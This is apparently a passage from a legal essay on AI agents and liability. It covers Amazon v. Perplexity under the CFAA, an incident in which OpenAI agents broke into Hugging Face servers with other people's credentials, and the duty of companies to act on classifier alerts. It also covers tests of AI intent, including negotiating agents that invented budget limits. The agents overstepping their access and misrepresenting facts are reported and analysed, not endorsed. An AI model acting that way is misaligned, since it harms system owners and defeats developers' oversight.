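The Ninth Circuit considered the word "accesses" in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which it decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome on Amazon's site, and sued when they kept visiting it. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop, and Perplexity appealed.

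The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser, running on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's servers. According to the news report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

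The court did not have to answer him. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges first found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. They then concluded that the user, not Perplexity, used the Assistant to gain access. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The opinion held that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the conclusion that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

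The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers, who were buying groceries, might have committed a crime by helping it, which seemed an odd result. The judges had to distinguish *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook with its users' permission but against Facebook's wishes. Ropes & Gray explain that the earlier decision focused on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers.

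Courts have already had to decide who performs an automated act. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the decision to the *Cablevision* case, in which the court held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, not the company that ran it, made the copies. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the actor past a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

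Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling covers only "access" under the CFAA on the facts before the court. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

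OpenAI could not easily use the argument that worked for Perplexity. Perplexity had a customer who gave the instructions and whose computer contacted Amazon. In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and the models were running in its own research environment. If an agent is a tool, the most obvious candidate for the person using it is OpenAI. But calling the agent a tool also removes the only candidate for the intent, because OpenAI's staff had aimed the tool at something else. Each description of the agent therefore solves one of the prosecutor's problems and creates another:

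| Element | The agent is OpenAI's tool | The agent is an actor of its own |
|---|---|---|
| "Whoever" | OpenAI, because the term includes companies | Nobody, because the term does not include software |
| "Accesses" | OpenAI, arguably | The agent |
| "Intentionally" | Hard to prove, because staff chose different targets | Fairly easy to argue, because the agent searched for a way in |
| Awareness of the facts | None that OpenAI has disclosed | Visible in the reasoning traces |

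A prosecutor would want to combine the first two answers in the middle column with the last two in the right-hand column. To allow that, a court would have to attribute the agent's state of mind to OpenAI, but the existing American rules for attribution cover only the states of mind of people.

### The British statute

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 largely avoids the argument about who accessed the computer. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they know is unauthorised. Starting a test run would easily count as causing a computer to perform a function. The person need not succeed or have a particular computer in mind.

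A prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the intent required by section 1 does not appear to be present. It identifies a possible gap in the law and raises the question of whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system that can do real harm to computers should be an offence. Recklessness is enough under section 3 of the act, which covers impairing the operation of a computer, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised. A British prosecutor would therefore have much the same trouble as an American one using section 1030(a)(5)(B).

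### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

On 30 September 2026, a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident, the result would read like an indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

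Replacing the AI agents with human employees shows how serious the conduct was. Readers would readily see the seriousness of a team of employees using other people's credentials to enter a company's servers and writing down that this was arguably unauthorised. But the replacement also adds something the prosecution lacks, a human being with a state of mind. SB 53's phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" has the same weakness, except that the imaginary employees come with a written record of their thoughts.

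Ohm does not seem to think the exercise proves a crime under existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws. Ohm recommended state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as other routes to accountability, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Read with those recommendations, the exercise is an argument that the law should treat these events as seriously as a break-in by a human.

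Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge "as the statute exists today". He also doubted that an amendment would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. This second doubt seems less persuasive, because a rule against recklessly releasing software that breaks into computers could cover both an AI agent and a program like Morris's without naming either.

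Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI governance lawyer, gave Johnson a more optimistic view of the existing statute. The first company could claim it did not know its agents would break in. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argued, the industry knows what its agents can do, and another break-in would be at least "knowing". Mishcon de Reya make the weaker claim that the next company will find it harder to plead ignorance.

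Anthropic found its three intrusions when it searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. Disclosing second does not show that Anthropic knew about OpenAI's experience when its own models were breaking in. A court would have to look at what each company knew when it ran its tests.

There is also a difference between knowing that agents sometimes break out and knowing that this one will. Suppose the chance of a break-in is 1 in 1,000 for each test run, and a company carries out 3,000 runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

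1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

The company can be almost sure that its agent will break into a computer at some point, even though a break-in is very unlikely in any particular run. Criminal courts are generally reluctant to treat this kind of statistical near-certainty as knowledge. A builder of skyscrapers may know from the statistics that somebody is likely to die over twenty years of construction, but he does not knowingly kill the worker who falls. Courts usually ask whether he took an unjustified risk.

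Kajunju's argument therefore supports a finding of recklessness better than one of knowledge, let alone intent. Repeated incidents make it much easier to show that a company knew of the danger and went ahead. Under the CFAA, though, that evidence can help only if the prosecutor also proves intentional access. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave AP the comparison of a tiger whose owner leaves the cage unlocked. This comparison, like the example of the dog that bites someone, supports a claim for compensation better than a conviction for an intentional crime.

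### Priorities and proceedings

On 2 June 2026, before the July incident, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases in which somebody "utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. The order expressly covers people who employ AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it may expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change the elements of an offence. The verbs "utilizes" and "employing" also fit a criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank much better than a laboratory that loses control of its agent.

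Senior officials seem to read the law roughly that way. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, which leaves open whether OpenAI violated it. AP reported that, as of 27 September, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation, although Hawley had opened a congressional one.

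*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was still legally unsettled.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill around the time of the hearing to make companies liable for hacking by AI agents. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, both operators and developers could face criminal and civil liability. The bill would amend the CFAA and require a different mental state for each group.

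*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the two tests. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to set reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The operator's test is harder for a prosecutor to meet, and stranger. Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a risk, so on a literal reading the operator must know something about the agent's attitude to risk. A court could instead read "recklessly" as describing conduct, so that the operator must know the agent was likely to act in a way no careful person would. Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment". That is easier to apply, because a court would consider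 whether the person who deployed the agent was reckless, rather than whether the agent was.

Suppose a small accountancy firm buys an agent to collect invoices from its suppliers' websites, and the agent breaks into one of them. If the law requires the firm to have known that the agent would cause damage, the firm is not liable unless it had seen the agent do something similar. If reckless deployment is enough, the firm could be liable for ignoring a prominent warning from the developer. The firm would probably not be liable under either standard if it had no warning of the break-in.

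Hawley described the developer's part of the plan as liability for "reckless design", but the test in 葉's summary is closer to negligence. "Should have known" means constructive knowledge, and failing to use reasonable safeguards is ordinary carelessness. A developer could therefore commit a federal crime without being aware of any risk. That would be a large change to a statute whose access offences all start with an intent requirement, particularly as Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

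For OpenAI and its main competitors, the knowledge requirement would hardly matter. They run tests such as ExploitGym to find out how well their models can hack, so they can't easily deny knowing that the models can do it. The trial would therefore be about safeguards. OpenAI could point to its isolated test environment, and the prosecution could point to the safeguards the company had left off and the warning in late May. Neither side would have to prove what the agents wanted, or attribute anyone's state of mind to them. But a new criminal statute could not apply to the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

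The words "should have known" also reduce a company's incentive to avoid testing. If the bill required actual knowledge, a developer that never measured its agent's hacking ability would be better off than one that did. Under the summarised wording, a court could ask what a sensible developer would have found out. A very small developer might reasonably have found out very little, and the operator would then be responsible for noticing what the agent was doing.

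## Deciding when a company knows what its AI system has recorded

The retailer in the heater case had stored 300 false messages that no employee had read, and OpenAI had stored reasoning traces of the Hugging Face break-in while, by its account, none of its staff knew about the break-in. A rule that depends on a company's knowledge must specify whether a stored record is enough to count as knowledge. The problem is most serious when people tell a chatbot that they plan to hurt themselves or somebody else, because many companies run software that scans for those messages.

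### Four facts inside "the system knew"

Suppose a man tells a chatbot on Monday night that he is going to shoot his former boss on Friday. People may say "the system knew" after any of four steps. First, the model processes the message by computing a reply, as it would if he had asked for a recipe. Second, a classifier (usually a separate, smaller model) scores the message, say 0.93 for violence. Third, if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, a program stores an alert in a queue. Fourth, an employee reads the alert, perhaps on Tuesday.

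Lawyers use several standards of knowledge. Actual knowledge means awareness. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes "reason to know" from "should have known." A person has reason to know a fact if they already have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. They should know it if they would have found it out by doing their duty to someone else, so only this standard can require an investigation.

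| What happened | Actual knowledge | Reason to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model processed the message | No | No | Only if the company had a duty to look for such messages |
| A classifier scored it | No | Probably not, if no employee sees the scores | Possibly, if a careful company would have acted on that score |
| A program stored an alert | Probably not | Arguably | Probably, after a reasonable time to read it |
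| An employee read it | Yes, of the words | Yes, if the words would alarm a reasonable reader | Yes, on the same condition |

The stored alert is the hardest of the four to classify. Under New York's commercial code, even an unopened letter can give a company notice, and a court could treat an alert from the company's own system the same way.

But an alert may contain very little information. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 100 of them reveal a real plan to hurt someone. The classifier catches 99 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about 10,000. The chance that a flagged conversation reveals a real plan is then

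99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01

One alert would probably not give the company reason to know of a plan. Twenty alerts about the same person are stronger evidence, but not twenty times stronger, because a classifier that wrongly flags one chapter of a crime novel will probably wrongly flag the next.

### *Raine* and the moderation scores

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent to ChatGPT. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty by April 2025, but the software never stopped a conversation. These remain allegations. MLex's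 *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge grouped twelve such suits and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned.

If the allegations are true, there was a score and perhaps a stored alert. The family also alleges that OpenAI could have sent messages to human reviewers, which suggests that nobody had read these messages. The family says that software that looks for patterns across a whole conversation "would have revealed" textbook warning signs in Adam's chats. That conditional wording makes this an argument about what OpenAI should have known. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably also want to establish whether all the scores existed at the time or somebody produced them later by running the chats through the same tool.

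A court should be slow to equate a classifier's output with knowledge, because a score is evidence that somebody has to weigh along with everything else. Hours before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose, and according to the complaint it scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. Nobody would accept that this score meant the company knew he was safe, so a score of 90 per cent should not by itself mean that the company knew he was in danger.

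The family's lawyers also rely on ChatGPT's reply, "I know what you're asking", as an acknowledgement that it understood. The reply shows that the model processed the message and produced a fitting answer, but not that anyone at OpenAI was aware of the message. A chatbot can also produce the same words when it has misunderstood.

Several of the claims in the case concern defective design, where what OpenAI knew about Adam matters less. TIME (2025) reports that the October 2025 amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, and that their lawyers will have to prove OpenAI was aware of the risks ChatGPT posed and disregarded them. To show this awareness, the complaint cites a statement OpenAI published in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". A company can know this about its chatbot without having heard of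 a particular user.

In California, a company can also be made to pay punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent had the guilty state of mind or approved the conduct. Unread alerts cannot meet that requirement, which may be why the complaint contains so much about executives, including an allegation that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing.

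OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is a real argument about causation and care, but it fits poorly with a claim that the company did not know he was in crisis. If OpenAI cites the system's responses to signs of crisis as its own good conduct, the family can ask why the same signs should not count against the company.

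### Tumbler Ridge, where people read the messages

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after detecting a violation of its usage policy. The company has also admitted that she evaded the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

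The claimants allege much more. According to IBTimes UK's summary, they say that software flagged several days of messages describing gun violence, that about twelve employees read them and saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", and that company leaders rejected the employees' recommendation to tell the police. British Columbia's own suit makes a similar allegation. In September, Weichel (2026) noted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that nobody had proved any of these allegations in court and that the contents of the chats had never become public.

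If employees did read the messages, the dispute is about what they learned. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack. Reading violent scenarios in June does not by itself amount to knowing about an attack on a particular school the following February. According to The Gentle Light's *OpenAI's role in Tumbler Ridge case prompts regulatory questions*, OpenAI says the activity fell short of its "imminent" threshold for calling the police. A company's internal threshold is relevant to whether it behaved reasonably, but it does not determine what its employees knew. If twelve trained reviewers thought the danger was imminent, their managers' disagreement would not change that, and the law would ordinarily attribute to the company what the reviewers learned in doing their jobs.

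Knowledge also matters only if the company had a duty to act on it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The duty came from the relationship between therapist and patient. Whether a chatbot company has a comparable relationship with its users is a separate question from what it knew. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Altman has apologised to the community for not alerting the police, but an apology does not establish a legal duty. OpenAI argued in its September motions to dismiss that the cases belong in British Columbia, so a ruling on them could settle where the trial happens without addressing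 what the company knew.

### Florida State University and warnings from outside

A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, and a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026, and the state sued the company and Altman in June. Neither step establishes that anyone at OpenAI knew, because a subpoena only demands evidence and a complaint only makes allegations. If the evidence shows only that the model processed the gunman's messages, the widow will need to argue that OpenAI should have been looking for them.

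A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has a different kind of evidence, because she wrote to the company herself. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. In November 2025 she sent OpenAI evidence of the abuse. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, but made no finding about what the company had known.

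Most of the difficulty with classifiers does not arise with Doe's message, because Doe named a person and described a danger, and somebody answered. OpenAI could still dispute whether the evidence was convincing, but it could not deny that it had received a warning.

### False statements and notice of an error

In United States defamation law, a private person must generally prove at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Spite is irrelevant. To be reckless in this sense, the publisher must actually have had serious doubts about whether the statement was true.

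In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. Walters sued, and a Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. Unlike the claims about the shootings, this case produced findings. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT came with warnings about errors. It also held that Walters had not shown negligence, because he had not identified any precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not. The court thought that finding OpenAI at fault merely for releasing a system that makes mistakes would amount to strict liability.

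Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it knew ChatGPT could invent facts. The court held that knowing that a system makes errors is not the same as knowing that a particular statement is false. The holding is surely right under the existing test, since every newspaper also knows that it will print some errors. But it makes actual malice almost impossible to prove against a chatbot company the first time its model produces a falsehood, because nobody at the company has seen the sentence.

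In the much older case of *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the files alone did not prove the *Times* "knew" of the errors, because the state of mind had to belong to the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. A chatbot company has no one in that role for each answer. The nearest equivalent is probably whoever can correct or block an output after a complaint.

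Notice therefore changes a defamation case more than any other fact. Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing. But the activist Robby Starbuck alleged that he told Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the attack on the US Capitol, and that it was still doing so months later. He sued in April 2025, and Meta settled that August. He then sued Google, alleging that it too had ignored his complaints. A settlement is not a finding of liability, but Starbuck's argument answers the objection that defeated Walters, because an employee who has read a convincing complaint can no longer claim to know only that the chatbot makes errors in general.

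Notice has limits as well. The complaint may be wrong, and a company that accepts every complaint will suppress true statements that their subjects dislike. The model may also produce a different version of the same falsehood later, and there is no entry in the weights to correct. The company can filter out the person's name, but that is a crude fix. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had earlier threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison. A sensible rule would treat notice of one false statement as notice of close variants, but not of every error about the same person.

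### Knowing that a user is a child

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates "companion" chatbots, which it defines broadly by their ability to sustain a human-like relationship. Some of its duties apply only to a user the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater.

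The act does not define "knows". Adam Raine died before the act existed, but his family's allegation that ChatGPT's saved memory recorded his age as 16 is a good test of the word. Perhaps no employee read that note, in which case, on a strict view, the company lacked actual knowledge. Yet it would be strange to let an operator use a customer's age to personalise the conversation and then deny having the information when a duty depends on it. A court could prevent this by treating the operator's use of the note as acceptance of what it contains. The question is harder when an age-estimation program gives a user a 60 per cent chance of being under 18, because an operator that treated everyone with that score as a minor would be wrong about two in five of them.

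The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), or GUARD Act, would largely replace the question of what a company knows with a duty to check users' ages. The bill, which the Judiciary Committee reported with amendments in May 2026, would require companies to freeze existing AI companion accounts until their users proved they were adults. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would have to keep out anyone the check identified as a minor. This ban depends on the result of the check rather than the user's real age, so a company would not breach it if a teenager fooled a reasonable check.

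The bill also contains criminal offences that apply to all chatbots, not only companions. One would forbid making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide or serious violence, with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence. An earlier draft covered users of any age and chatbots that merely "encourage" such acts. This offence concerns what the company knows about how its chatbot behaves with minors, so a record of many similar conversations would be better evidence than a flag on one.

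Another California law, AB 1043, uses a third technique. As enacted in 2025, it requires operating systems to send apps a signal of the user's age range starting in January 2027. It deems a developer that receives the signal to have actual knowledge of that range, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. Although this is effectively constructive knowledge, developers know in advance which record counts.

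### The incentive not to look

If a stored alert counts as knowledge, a company that scans conversations takes on a liability that a careless competitor avoids by not scanning. American courts created nearly the same problem for early online services. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed and had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages, largely because it moderated them. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content and for removing it in good faith. OpenAI has pleaded section 230 in *Raine*, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, but the protection is a poor fit when the company's own model wrote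 the words.

One reply is to require every company to monitor chats, which removes the careless company's advantage but also burdens users. In eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe points out that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. If the earlier example is realistic, most flagged users would be harmless, and some people in distress might stop writing to the chatbot without turning to anyone else. Limits on how long a company may keep chats would also restrict what its reviewers could check.

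A second reply is to rely on constructive knowledge, so that a company answers for what a careful competitor would have discovered. But the whole industry might stop looking and then defend that as normal practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defense in *The T.J. Hooper*, an American negligence case from 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that doesn't use classifiers for threats of violence, which are already in use elsewhere.

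Wilful blindness covers a company that deliberately turns its detectors down. Just Security describes the prosecution of Backpage, a site for prostitution advertisements, whose managers allegedly capped the number of alerts they sent to the national centre for missing children. Prosecutors used the cap as evidence of criminal intent. Wilful blindness is harder to prove against a company that never built a detector, unless someone can show that the company suspected what the detector would find. Just Security also notes that under *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a company does not aid criminals merely by knowing that they use its service and failing to do more about it.

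The third reply is a safe harbour, which protects a company that follows specified steps. Federal law on child sexual abuse images partly works this way. An online service must report such images once it has actual knowledge of them, and it has limited immunity for reporting, but it has no duty to search for them. In 2023 Facebook made about 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267. The services differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that protecting companies that search does not persuade every company to search.

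For threats made to a chatbot, the best rule probably combines a duty with a safe harbour:

> A provider must scan conversations for threats to life. A trained person must read every alert above the approved threshold within 24 hours, and must notify the police if he or she reasonably believes that the danger is serious. A provider that does this is not liable merely because its software processed, scored or stored a message.

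The draft rule does not depend on what the system knew. Complying with it would be expensive but feasible for a large company. At three minutes each, the roughly 10,100 daily alerts in the earlier example would take about 505 hours to review, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A regulator would have to approve the alert threshold, because a company that set its own could raise it until there were no alerts left to review. Reviewers would still have to judge how serious a threat was. Under the rule, the person who read the messages makes that decision, and a manager who had not read them could not overrule it.

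## Proving what an AI system was aiming at

Under that draft rule, a court would examine what a human reviewer read and decided. Other rules depend on what the AI system itself was trying to do. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer "to" subvert controls, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to identify the goal a system was pursuing. The legislature decides whether an AI's aim should matter. Once a rule refers to that aim, somebody has to prove it, and that requires a definition an expert can test.

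### Four kinds of intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, turns concepts from criminal law into conditions that software could meet.

An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted differently, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.

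Means-end intent covers the steps an agent must take to reach its aim. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt him.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent does not aim at but considers almost certain to follow from the action or from achieving its aim. In Ashton's example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb has a 5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are unlikely when he plants it. But he obliquely intends their deaths, because he needs the plane to explode and they will almost certainly die if it does. If the test considered only how likely the deaths were when he planted the bomb, its unreliability would give him a defence.

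Ulterior intent concerns the future. If an AI purchasing agent is committed on Monday to forging an approval whenever a manager fails to reply, it has ulterior intent that day, even if every manager replies until Thursday. Ashton thinks such a commitment may be easier to prove in software with a fixed policy than in a person.

A drafter needs to know whether a rule covers side effects as well as aims. The *Model Penal Code* treats an almost certain side effect as something caused knowingly, so a ban on "purposely" causing harm would not cover it.

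Ashton's definition of direct intent, read literally, is too broad because it covers every avoidable risk. It lets a court infer that an agent aimed at a result whenever the agent had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. This works for Ashton's example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But a man who drives to work when he could take a train he thinks is safer would also count as directly intending to crash.

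### Whether the agent would have acted otherwise

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a better way to separate aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

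In simplified form, an agent that did *a* when it could have done *b* intended the outcomes Y if

U(a) ≤ U(b, with Y secured)

Here U is the score the agent expects, and "with Y secured" means that *b* would also bring about Y. Y must be the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, so it excludes side effects that don't affect the choice.

Suppose a haulage company's AI agent chooses a lorry's route, and the agent's score is 100 minus the journey time in minutes. The motorway takes 60 minutes and the village road takes 40, but on the village road the lorry will crack an old bridge. A second company's agent faces the same choice but gets 30 extra points if a rival's lorries run late, which they will if the bridge closes. Both agents choose the village road.

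| What the investigator secures on the motorway route | Motorway score, first agent | Motorway score, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| The lorry arrives in 40 minutes | 60 | 60 |
| The bridge cracks anyway | 40 | 70 |
| Both | 60 | 90 |
| *Village score, for comparison* | *60* | *90* |

The records of the two journeys might look identical even though the agents had different aims. The first agent would find the motorway as good as the village if it also led to a quick arrival, whether or not the bridge cracked. It therefore aimed to arrive quickly, and the damage was a side effect. The second agent would find the motorway as good only if it led to both a quick arrival and a cracked bridge, so it intended both. An investigator who changed only one fact at a time could wrongly conclude that the second agent had intended neither.

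The first agent may still have obliquely intended the damage. Ashton's definition probably applies if the agent estimated a 98 per cent chance that the bridge would crack, but if it estimated 20 per cent, a court could find recklessness at most. Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out oblique intent, but Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adds it to two earlier definitions of the same type.

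A language model has no table of scores for an expert to read. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which the investigator makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They prove that this test matches the original definition only for an agent that always makes the best choice, whatever the investigator changes, and that switches to a different choice only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet this condition only approximately at best.

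They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it could get the coin immediately.

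Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 gave the first answer to get him medical help.

Another trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, and so did not intend to teach him how to make it. Or the name may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, and the teaching might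 have been intentional. An expert witness could add a control, such as "I have never heard of C-4". If GPT-4 still refused, the name probably caused the refusal, and the original result would be poor evidence of an aim.

### Persistence and bluffing

In the first of two experiments by Gervais and Nay, an agent building a web server never changed its objective. The researchers randomised the order and severity of the faults they introduced, and the agent succeeded most often when all four types of fault occurred at once. They think this was because small repairs were then useless, so the agent abandoned the failing tools and tried something new, such as another programming language. In some of the runs where they counted the agent as giving up, it had written complete code that the faults prevented from running. They compare this to the criminal law of attempts, under which a person can intend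 a crime that turns out to be impossible.

This is good evidence that the agent was trying to build a working server, but the experimenters had told it to build one. The dispute in a trial will usually be about a harm nobody asked for, and the agent's persistence at its assigned task does not establish whether it also aimed at that harm.

The second experiment is closer to that problem. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, without templates or scripts. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their original objectives, which Gervais and Nay call "strategic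 misrepresentation".

The invented ceilings were useful to the agent that cited them, but a model might mention a budget simply because negotiators in its training text often do. To test this, an experimenter could have the seller accept the buyer's ideal price in the first message. If the buyer's agent still cited a ceiling, it was probably imitating the way people negotiate, but if it stopped, it had probably been citing one to get a lower price.

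Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested selected behaviours in controlled environments, and that their results do not represent all AI systems or establish consciousness or moral agency. They disclose that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed, ran and initially evaluated the experiments with minimal human steering. They present this as a further example of AI autonomy, but opposing counsel would ask for a person to check the scoring.

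### Scoring intent, and finding it in the design

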